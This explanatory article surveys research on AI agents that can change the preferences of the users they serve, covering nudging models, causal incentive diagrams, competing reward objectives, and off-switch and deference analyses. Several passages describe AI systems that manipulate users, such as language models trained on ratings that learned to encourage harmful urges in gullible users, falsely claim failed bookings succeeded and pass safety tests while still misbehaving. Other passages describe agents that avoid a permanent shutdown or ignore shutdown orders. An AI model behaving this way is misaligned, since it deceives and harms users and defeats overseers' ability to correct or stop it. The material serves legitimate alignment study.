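If a stronger nudge makes 80 per cent of B-users want A, then 90 per cent of all users want A, and the agent does best to serve A even to someone who asks for B. The answer to the question no longer affects the agent's best action, so influence has replaced learning.

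The agent can also combine asking and nudging, using the answers to find the users for whom a nudge is worthwhile. If it asks first and then uses the original nudge, with strength 0.6, only on people who answered "A", it is right 86 per cent of the time. That is better than either action alone, and better than nudging everyone before asking. The average belief rises only from 0.5 to 0.56.

### Rewriting a changing preference as a constant type

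A modeller can also remove the changing preference from the model without altering anyone's behaviour. Instead of saying that the nudge changes what the user wants, the modeller gives each user a permanent type that records what they would want in either case:

| Type | Wants if left alone | Wants if nudged | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | 50% |
| Persuadable | B | A | 30% |
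| Always B | B | B | 20% |

Each user's type is fixed, so the nudge only reveals that a persuadable user was always someone who wants A after a nudge. As before, half the users want A if left alone, and 80 per cent do if nudged.

This works for any number of steps. A type ω records the person's preference after every possible history h, so the changing preference is θ = f(ω, h), with ω drawn once at the start. ω also includes any random drift. The number of types grows quickly. With two possible actions at each step, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of one to three actions, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 types for a user who wants either A or B after each sequence. The construction resembles the proof of Armstrong and colleagues' partial converse, which also specifies in advance how the environment would respond to every sequence of actions.

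Other shares than those in the table would produce the same overall figures. For example, every user might have an 80 per cent chance of wanting A after a nudge, whatever they would have wanted without it. The nudge would then change what half the users want, rather than the 30 per cent in the table, and 10 per cent of all users would move from A to B. Even if an experiment nudged users at random, its overall figures would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because nobody can observe the same user at the same moment both with and without the nudge.

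With constant types, the designer can define correct service as serving what the user wants at the end, or as serving what the user would have wanted if left alone. Both definitions then depend only on ω and the agent's actions. The second is the counterfactual repair with "do nothing" as the default policy. The table shows how often the agent succeeds under each definition, using the nudge with strength 0.6.

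| Action | Success by what the user wants at the end | Success by what the user would have wanted if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Serve A without asking | 50% | 50% |
| Ask | 80% | 80% |
| Nudge | 80% | 50% |
| Nudge, then ask | 80% | 62% |

Under the counterfactual definition, nudging doesn't help, and it makes the user's answer less informative because a persuadable user now tends to answer "A". This agrees with a result of Everitt and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a counterfactual agent would interfere with the user's feedback only to make it more informative. They caution that this incentive could still lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

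*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and in total. The baseline for measuring this shift depends on the context, and might be minimal intervention or the effect of a human tutor. Leaving the person alone is not always a sensible baseline, because a pupil who comes to enjoy algebra has changed a great deal compared with a pupil nobody taught.

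Rewriting θ as a constant type does not settle which definition is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tells two different stories about the same mathematical model, and influence that seems objectionable in one can seem desirable in the other.

### What a causal diagram can settle

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give exact tests for whether an agent in a model could benefit from learning a variable or from influencing it. They use causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly affect the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Their results cover a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

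A variable X has value of information if the agent could get more reward by observing X before deciding. This is possible if and only if X, when added to the agent's observations, can provide information about a reward that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the other observations provide. For example, a program that predicts students' grades may gain from observing which school they went to, but not from observing their gender if gender has no effect on grades in the diagram.

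The definition applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect. Otherwise the agent would have to observe a consequence of its choice before making it.

X has value of control if the agent could get more reward by setting it, whether or not the agent has any means of doing so. For example, an umbrella seller would pay to control the weather despite being unable to change it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older definition, which describes value of control as what a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the variable. A positive value is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from X to the reward after removing the arrows from observations the agent has no use for.

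Everitt and Carey's paper therefore adds the instrumental control incentive, which concerns what the agent can gain by influencing X with its decision. This incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The table applies the three tests to an agent that decides which option to serve and whether to nudge the user first.

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
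|---|---|---|---|
| A constant or drifting preference | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| An influenced preference, before the nudge | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| An influenced preference, after the nudge | Not defined | Possible | Possible |

Learning a preference and influencing it can have the same value, so the value alone does not distinguish them. Suppose the two-option user's preference is fixed and the agent assigns each option a probability of 0.5. Learning the preference for certain would raise success from 50 to 100 per cent, and so would a wizard who made every user want A. The agent itself can influence the preference only if the model has an arrow from the agent's decision to the preference.

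Designers can remove the incentive by changing the reward. A content recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable, because the posts it chooses affect users' opinions, which in turn affect their clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts, so designers could train the model on posts that users see individually.

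If the diagram has no such chain, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but finding one shows only that the incentive is possible. The diagram is the same for a nudge that sways 60 per cent of users and one that sways 0.6 per cent. The designer also has to know the causal relationships already, so cannot use the diagram to find out whether the menu app's promotion or the weather made people want soup.

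An agent may also change a preference as a side effect, even when it has no incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tests objectives designed so that the agent does not try to control a delicate variable, such as the user's preferences. In a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the objectives removed the incentive to manipulate preferences but did not guarantee safety, because the environment was unstable.

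The test's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes in the diagram. If a constant type replaces the changing preference, no arrow leads from the agent's decision to the type, so the test detects no incentive to control it. The agent still earns just as much by nudging persuadable users and serving them A, but the diagram now shows the reward as depending directly on the agent's actions and the user's type. To detect the influence, the modeller has to include what the user currently wants as a separate variable.

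## A formal model of which preference counts when the agent can change it

A causal diagram can show that an agent might gain by changing what a person wants, but the designer still has to decide whether to judge the agent by the old preference or the new one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume that the agent always knows the person's current preference, so the difficulties they find come from the preference changing, not from the agent's ignorance of it.

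### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In a dynamic-reward MDP, which has a separate reward function R_θ for each preference θ, the transition function is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next preference. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people pick up all of these together.

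In their main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, whatever he was before. There is only one world state, so nothing else changes. The two versions of Bob score the agent's actions differently:

| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy theories |
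|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

These scores also cover times when Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob doesn't want the agent to show him conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the conspiracy theorist wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing in them. No policy is best by both standards, so Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

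### Eight ways to score the agent

An objective must specify which version of Bob scores each step. The table gives the best policy under each objective when the agent has ten steps. It first shows the policy if Bob starts as his natural self, then the policy if he starts as a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Preference that scores each step | Bob starts natural | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
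|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he holds at that step | Always show | Always show |
| Final reward | The one he holds at the end | Always show | Always show |
| Initial reward | The one he held at the start | Do nothing | Always show |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have held at that step without the agent | Do nothing | Show once, then stop |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one he holds at that step, but the agent must not alter how his preferences develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
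| Myopic reward | The one he holds now, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing | Always show |
| Privileged reward | One the designer chooses in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every preference he could come to hold | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to make Bob a conspiracy theorist or keep him one, and desirable to leave him alone. They acknowledge that these are their own moral judgements.

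Under the real-time objective, the agent loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing. If there were only one or two steps, the agent would leave Bob alone, but with three or more, converting him earns more. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

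The final-reward objective makes the agent convert Bob even if it has only one step, because he scores that step after becoming a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100 instead of −100. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the standard training of chat assistants, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model might then learn to win them over by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. The comparison is loose, and Carroll and colleagues also list the same training method under the myopic objective.

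Under the initial-reward objective, the agent protects Bob's natural preferences if he starts with them, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. If he somehow returned to his natural self, the agent would convert him again. The natural shifts objective avoids this by using the preferences he would have had if the agent had done nothing. He would have been a conspiracy theorist for only one step, so the agent shows him one more conspiracy theory and then stops.

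### Why the other objectives also fail

The natural shifts objective works for Bob but not for Derek, whose story Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his assistant persuaded him to become one, he would hate the life and score every further step at −10. Without the assistant, he would keep his ambition, so an assistant following either the initial-reward or the natural shifts objective would make him a poet and keep him one, while an assistant following the real-time objective would leave him alone.

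Derek's case also shows that an agent that scores everything by a person's initial preference can still change that preference. It changes Derek's because he initially wanted to become a poet, and his later dislike of the result does not count.

A shorter planning horizon does not solve the problem either. It can remove the incentive to convert Bob, but it can also exclude the later harm from clickbait, which earns more reward at first and then makes users distrust the recommendations. A myopic recommender therefore shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it. Over a longer horizon, the real-time objective favours ordinary news until the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer reduce future reward. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but they can also let a system learn how to make users addicted.

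The two cautious objectives avoid the mistakes with Bob, Derek and clickbait. The constrained objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the agent. ParetoUD (short for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence as long as the whole policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must choose one that it cannot improve according to one of these preferences without making it worse according to another.

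Both cautious objectives can rule out useful help. For example, a personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge then, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are identical to Bob's, so both objectives rule out the nudge. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Diana and Bob the same way. Carroll and colleagues think that nudging her is hard to judge, since it may help her or fail to respect her wishes.

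ParetoUD can also produce strange compromises. Suppose the agent could send Bob fact-checks, which natural Bob scores at 50 and the conspiracy theorist at −150. Thirteen fact-checks would fail the test, because the conspiracy theorist prefers the agent to do nothing. But ten fact-checks and three conspiracy theories would pass:

| | Thirteen steps of doing nothing | Ten fact-checks and three conspiracy theories |
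|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 130 | 200 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,300 | −1,200 |

Both versions of Bob now prefer the mixture to doing nothing, so ParetoUD rules out doing nothing. Natural Bob has to accept some conspiracy theories to satisfy a version of himself who might never exist if the agent left him alone. With these scores, every policy that passes the test and includes fact-checks must include at least one conspiracy theory for every four of them.

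Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. They support this using a few small examples with invented scores, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Objections and replies

Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the world state and using a single reward function doesn't avoid the choice, because the function still has to score a step on which two versions of Bob disagree. If it uses his preference at that step, it is the same as the real-time objective. If it doesn't specify whose preference to use, the question of which preference counts remains open.

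Adding up the real-time rewards is meaningful only if 100 points for one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points for the other. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if the scores are right, the agent should convert Bob because he gains far more than he loses. The two versions could also exaggerate their scores. Over ten steps, natural Bob could prevent the conversion by scoring the first conspiracy theory below −800. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and so on.

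This reply shows that choosing the real-time objective requires an assumption, not provided by the model, about how to compare a person's different selves. It does not prove that the objective is wrong.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function, or that anyone could find it. This is their answer to a third objection, that the agent should simply learn what Bob truly wants. To find such a function, researchers would have to either correct for every bias in Bob's answers, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible from behaviour alone, or question him when he was fully informed, calm and impartial, a state that no one reaches.

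The model also needs a definition of doing nothing. A recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Their reward functions also cannot directly represent what a person thinks about having their preferences changed. They suggest letting people score the change from one preference to another, which could help distinguish Diana from Bob if Diana welcomes the change and Bob does not.

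The same questions arise when a whole society's values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a population rather than a single user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social connections and differences between people. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system aligned to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

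### When the agent cannot see the preference

Carroll and colleagues show that once a designer has chosen an objective, adding the history to the state turns their model into an ordinary MDP. If θ is hidden, the result is a POMDP, and what the agent has to infer depends on the objective.

| Objective | What the agent has to know | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time or myopic | What Bob wants now | From his current behaviour |
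| Final | What he will want at the end | By asking him at the end |
| Initial | What he wanted at the start | From signals he gave before the agent influenced him |
| Natural shifts | What he would want now without the agent | Only from a causal model |
| Constrained real-time | What he wants now, and whether the agent has changed how his preferences develop | From his behaviour and a causal model |
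| ParetoUD | Every preference he could come to hold, with its scores | From people who already hold those preferences |

Bob's final preference is the easiest to check, but using it gives the agent the most freedom to influence him. The natural shifts objective limits that influence better, but it relies on a preference Bob may never hold once the agent has acted.

Errors in the agent's belief can also lead to unwanted influence. Let p be the agent's probability that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. On a single step, showing a conspiracy theory has an expected score of

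100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

and doing nothing has an expected score of

−100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p.

Showing Bob a conspiracy theory is better when p is above 110/310, or about 35 per cent. A myopic agent with p = 0.4 therefore shows him one, although it believes he is probably his natural self. If he is, this mistake turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the agent will then be correct to treat him as one.

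A real-time agent with two steps is even more sensitive. It leaves Bob alone if it is certain that he is his natural self, but converts him if it assigns more than about a 6 per cent probability to his already being a conspiracy theorist.

Under the initial-reward objective, the threshold is again 35 per cent. In this example, Bob's state after a single action depends only on what the agent did, so it no longer gives evidence about what he originally wanted. Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.4, shows him a conspiracy theory and then receives two signals, each correct with probability 0.8, that he likes it. An agent that accounts for its influence keeps its belief about the original Bob at 0.4. An agent that assumes his preferences are fixed raises it to 0.73 and then 0.91, and becomes confident that it was right to show him conspiracy theories. If the agent had asked before acting, a signal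 that Bob was his natural self would have lowered p to 0.14, and the agent would have left him alone.

The natural shifts objective is sensitive to errors about what would have happened without the agent. Suppose designers study users of a website that promotes conspiracy theories and wrongly conclude that 40 per cent of people like Bob would come to believe the theories even without the agent. This figure is above the threshold, so the agent shows Bob the theories.

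Similarly, the constrained objective protects Bob only if the agent's causal model is right. An agent that believes its posts don't affect him will think every policy satisfies the constraint.

In the original example, ParetoUD requires the agent to do nothing, regardless of what it believes about Bob's current state, but only if natural Bob is on its list. If designers collected scores only from conspiracy theorists, the agent would always show conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues outline a way to learn the list from a varied group of people. Their method assumes that different people can share the same θ and that preferences change by the same rules in everyone. It also assumes that researchers can observe θ, so it does not solve the problem of hidden preferences.

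### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach. They start with an ordinary reward and remove the part that the agent earns by influencing the person. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective scores an action in three steps:

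1. Choose a default way for the agent to behave.
2. Work out how the delicate variable would develop under that default.
3. Calculate the reward for the proposed action, including its effects on everything else, but with the delicate variable developing as in step 2.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

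If the agent sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. The objective stops the agent from causing the change on purpose but lets it benefit from a change that has already happened. In Bob's case, the agent would leave natural Bob alone but keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for the delicate variable. A designer can keep it at its present value, use a rule for how it usually changes, or simulate a trusted default policy. The choice of baseline can change what the agent does. Suppose the two-option user wants A today, and the agent has to order A or B for tomorrow. The table shows the chance that the user wants A tomorrow under different baselines.

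| Baseline | Chance of wanting A tomorrow | Agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Today's preference stays fixed | 100% | A |
| The preference drifts with a switch rate of 0.1 | 90% | A |
| A salesperson persuades 70 per cent of such users to want B | 30% | B |

If no salesperson visits and the agent does not influence the user, ordering B is wrong nine times in ten. The objective prevents the agent from gaining by changing the preference, but a bad baseline makes the agent serve a preference the user is unlikely to have.

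Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that a path-specific objective needs, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent can no longer calculate the objective when part of the delicate state is hidden. A designer who knows the hidden part still can. But in an assistance POMDP, the designer usually doesn't know the preference either and has to estimate both the preference and its baseline.

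They also require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to cause harm. In their simulated recommender, users became more interested in whatever it showed them. All three baselines slowed this change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still changed because an accurate recommender kept showing users the same topics, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

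### Language models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when they are trained only to please users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated the replies as those users would. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations, which they treated as having received a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, which they treated as having received a thumbs down.

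They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Advice that led to a risky but initially pleasant choice | To leave out the risks |
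| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found similar increases with three sizes of another model, Gemma-2.

In one version of the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from their profiles, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a separate test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model could also identify gameable users from an arbitrary clue, such as whether they liked red or blue.

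One version gave both kinds of user the same opening message, so the model had to infer each user's type from the conversation, as the agent in an assistance POMDP does. After training, 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users were harmful. Better inference would have reduced the harm to other users but harmed more of the gameable ones.

One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was adding examples from standard safety training, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this remedy, a model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were gameable scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

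They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the error.

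All the users were simulated, and some settings were deliberately unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real people give feedback like this. They did not test the trained models on real users, partly because that could raise ethical problems.

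The experiments also provide less evidence about changing preferences than about exploiting existing ones. In the therapy setting, the model learned which users would reward a harmful reply, without having to change what they wanted. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's values. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the model influenced what users did and their later ratings reflected the result. However, training covered only one or two turns of conversation, while Bob's agent under the real-time objective needs at least three steps for converting him to be worthwhile. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon would lead to more manipulation.

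## A robot with an off switch and a user whose preferences drift

An off switch lets people stop a robot whose objective turns out to be wrong, as long as the robot does not disable it. A robot trying to do what the user wants has some reason to leave the switch working, because a user who reaches for it is probably trying to prevent something they don't want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out how strong this reason is. The user's preference in the game does not change, so a robot that keeps learning about it may eventually no longer need to consult the user. If the preference drifts, the robot always has more to learn, but it may also gain by stopping the drift.

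### The value of letting the person decide

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch, and earn U.
- It can switch itself off and earn 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

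A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least 0, so waiting earns max(U, 0). Without waiting, the robot does best to act if U is positive on average and to switch itself off otherwise, which earns max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This quantity is never negative. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the quantity equals E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm the person prevents by saying no.

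*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the formula with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

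The result depends on the link between the person's decision and U. If lightning might switch the robot off while it waits, the robot gains nothing by waiting, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

### Fully updated deference

The robot gains less from deferring as it learns. The essay *updated deference* raises this as an objection to using uncertainty as a safeguard. It describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and believes that people know. When the AI sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong function. It should then welcome shutdown if it expects people to do reasonably well afterwards.

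But the AI can do better by watching people until it has worked out which function is correct, and then pursuing that function itself, probably more effectively than they would. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes learning.

Uncertainty that no observation can remove doesn't help either, because the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had one fixed objective. This would be harmless if the average were what people wanted. The essay argues that nobody knows how to write down initial beliefs that reliably produce such an average, so people would still need the switch.

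*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to CHAI, the research centre led by Russell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who worked with Russell, acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what information the agent can get elsewhere and on how accurate its confidence is.

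In simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of ten actions at each step, and the robot may do something else. As the robot learned what the person wanted, it provided more value than a robot that always obeyed, and its obedience, the probability that it follows an order, fell until it followed only the orders that were right. Milli and colleagues prove that the best policy is to obey every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. So in this setting, a designer who requires complete obedience from a robot with an accurate model gives up some of the value it could provide.

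### Drift keeps the answer worth having

The objection and the simulations both assume a fixed preference, but the two-option user's preference drifts. We can therefore use this example to test whether drift gives the agent a lasting reason to ask. Suppose the agent earns 1 for serving the option the user wants, −1 for serving the other option, and 0 for stopping.

If the preference were constant, ten A signals would leave the agent almost certain, and a perfectly reliable answer would be worth about two millionths of a unit. When the preference switches at a rate of 0.1, the agent's confidence before the next signal never rises above 0.872. At that confidence, serving A without asking earns 0.743 on average. With a perfect answer, the agent serves the right option every time and earns 1, so the answer is worth 0.257.

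That figure assumes that the agent can serve B when the user turns down A, but the off switch only lets it do A or stop. A perfect veto is therefore worth half as much, 0.128, which is the chance that the user wants B multiplied by the one unit of harm the veto prevents.

Perfect answers make the agent more confident, but its doubt soon returns as the user's preference drifts. If the user answers perfectly at every step, the agent's confidence is 0.9 before each new answer, and the answer is still worth 0.2. At a slower switch rate of 0.01, an answer is worth only 0.02 one step after the last one, 0.04 after two steps and 0.06 after three. If asking lowers the user's reward by 0.05, an agent that asks whenever an answer is worth at least that much will ask at every third step. With slower drift, the agent asks less often but never stops, whereas it would stop if the preference were constant.

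Real answers are less reliable, so the table compares a perfect answer with one that is right 80 per cent of the time. In both cases, the user has given a long run of A signals and then fallen silent. The answer can be advice, which leaves the agent free to do whatever it thinks best, or a binding veto, which requires the agent to stop if the user says no.

| Silent steps | Confidence in A | Perfect advice | Advice that is 80% accurate | Binding veto that is 80% accurate |
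|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.257 | 0 | −0.072 |
| One | 0.797 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Two | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.124 | 0.062 |

In the first row, an answer of "B" would lower the agent's confidence in A only to 0.629, so the agent would serve A whatever the user said, and the advice has no value. After one silent step, the agent is slightly less reliable than the user and begins to act on the answer. This assumes that silence is uninformative. If users tend to speak up when they want a change, silence is evidence for A, and the agent's confidence falls more slowly.

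The zero in the first row also counts only the current step. If the agent can ask again at the next step, it will serve the right option at that step 80 per cent of the time if it skips the first question and 85 per cent if it asks both times. The improvement comes from cases where the user answers "B" twice in a row, which is convincing in a way that a single "B" is not. The first answer is therefore worth about 0.10 one step later, although it changes nothing at the current step. An agent that plans only one step ahead would ask too seldom.

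Even a person who never errs may not reveal their goal through an action, because the same action can be right for more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses such actions. For example, a cook making soup has to fetch stock first, while a cook making stew can start with either stock or meat. If the robot considers the two dishes equally likely and sees the cook fetch stock, its belief in soup rises only to two thirds, however reliable the cook is. This problem does not arise in the calculations for the two-option user, because each answer names A or B.

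### Listening without obeying

The negative figure in the table shows that an agent can value a user's answer without being willing to let it decide. Neth makes this point with the hotel. Suppose its value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, but her answer is misleading with a small probability ε. Letting her decide is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

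If ε is more than about 1.2 per cent, this is less than the 40 that Rob gets by booking at once. Alice may give the wrong answer because she mishears the question, lies, or deceives herself about what she wants. If Rob could listen to her and then decide for itself, listening would never lower its expected reward, but with an error rate of 2 per cent Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring is

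σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because people are more likely to approve better actions, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term can easily be too small to outweigh the second when the robot is fairly sure and the person is unreliable, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a person whose decisions contain random errors.

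One reply is that a robot should not defer when the person is probably wrong. Neth accepts that refusing can be rational from the robot's point of view, but points out that the robot's initial beliefs then matter. The off-switch game was attractive because designers seemed not to need an accurate account of human preferences. If the person's answers can mislead the robot, designers must instead give it accurate initial beliefs, which may be just as hard to specify.

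Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent may also turn down free information if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. Such doubts would be reasonable, because exact updating takes too much computation in complicated cases.

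A user might want the agent to obey even when the agent knows better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between accepting people's orders and trying to avoid them. In the two-option example, after a long run of A signals and one "no", overruling the user earns 0.26 more than stopping, so the agent will stop if the user's dislike of being overruled outweighs that gain. But the agent could also avoid a "no" by not asking, since serving A without asking earns 0.072 more than asking and obeying. For the agent to ask and obey, the user has to dislike not being asked as well, and the agent has to know about both dislikes.

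### Switching off for a step or for good

So far, a veto has stopped the agent for one step. Whether a stop is temporary or permanent doesn't matter in a single round, but it matters a lot when preferences drift, because a user who rejects A today may want it again next week.

Suppose the user wants B now, the agent can offer only A, and five steps remain after this one. If the agent stays on and can tell what the user wants at each later step, it can serve A in an average of 1.16 of those steps. A permanent shutdown prevents a loss of 1 now but gives up a gain of 1.16 later. An agent that maximises the user's reward at each step would therefore serve A by mistake now rather than ask a question whose answer might switch it off for good. If only four steps remain, the later gain is 0.82, and the agent would ask.

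The drift that makes a temporary veto valuable thus also gives the agent a reason to avoid a permanent one. The agent resembles the AI in *updated deference* that prefers to be running when it has finished learning, except that this agent is waiting for the user's preferences to change. Designers could reduce the conflict by letting the user restart the agent. *The Veto Variable* summarises a different solution, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent's incomplete preferences leave it neutral between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

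### When the agent's model is wrong

People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but the same mistake can remove the robot's incentive to shut down when told to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action earns 2 if the hidden parameter θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1, while a safe action earns 1. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate that the risky action earns 54 when θ is 1. In that case, the robot takes the risky action whatever its belief about θ, and ignores an instruction to shut down.

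The two values of θ are equally likely, so in 5 per cent of cases this happens and θ = 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The result in the other cases is at most 2, so the average can't be positive whatever the person does. Carey then adds a rule that forces the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The person can now get an average result of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down the robot if it refuses. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a design that gives the robot no reason to remove the module.

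Carey's argument differs from the problem of fully updated deference. His robot fails because part of its model is wrong, so even unlimited evidence about θ would not correct it.

An agent that tracks a drifting preference can go wrong in the same way if it assumes too little drift. If it assumes a switch rate of 0.01 when the true rate is 0.1, it values a perfect answer after a long run of A signals at 0.027 instead of the correct 0.257. If asking reduces reward by 0.1, it will not ask at that point, although it should.

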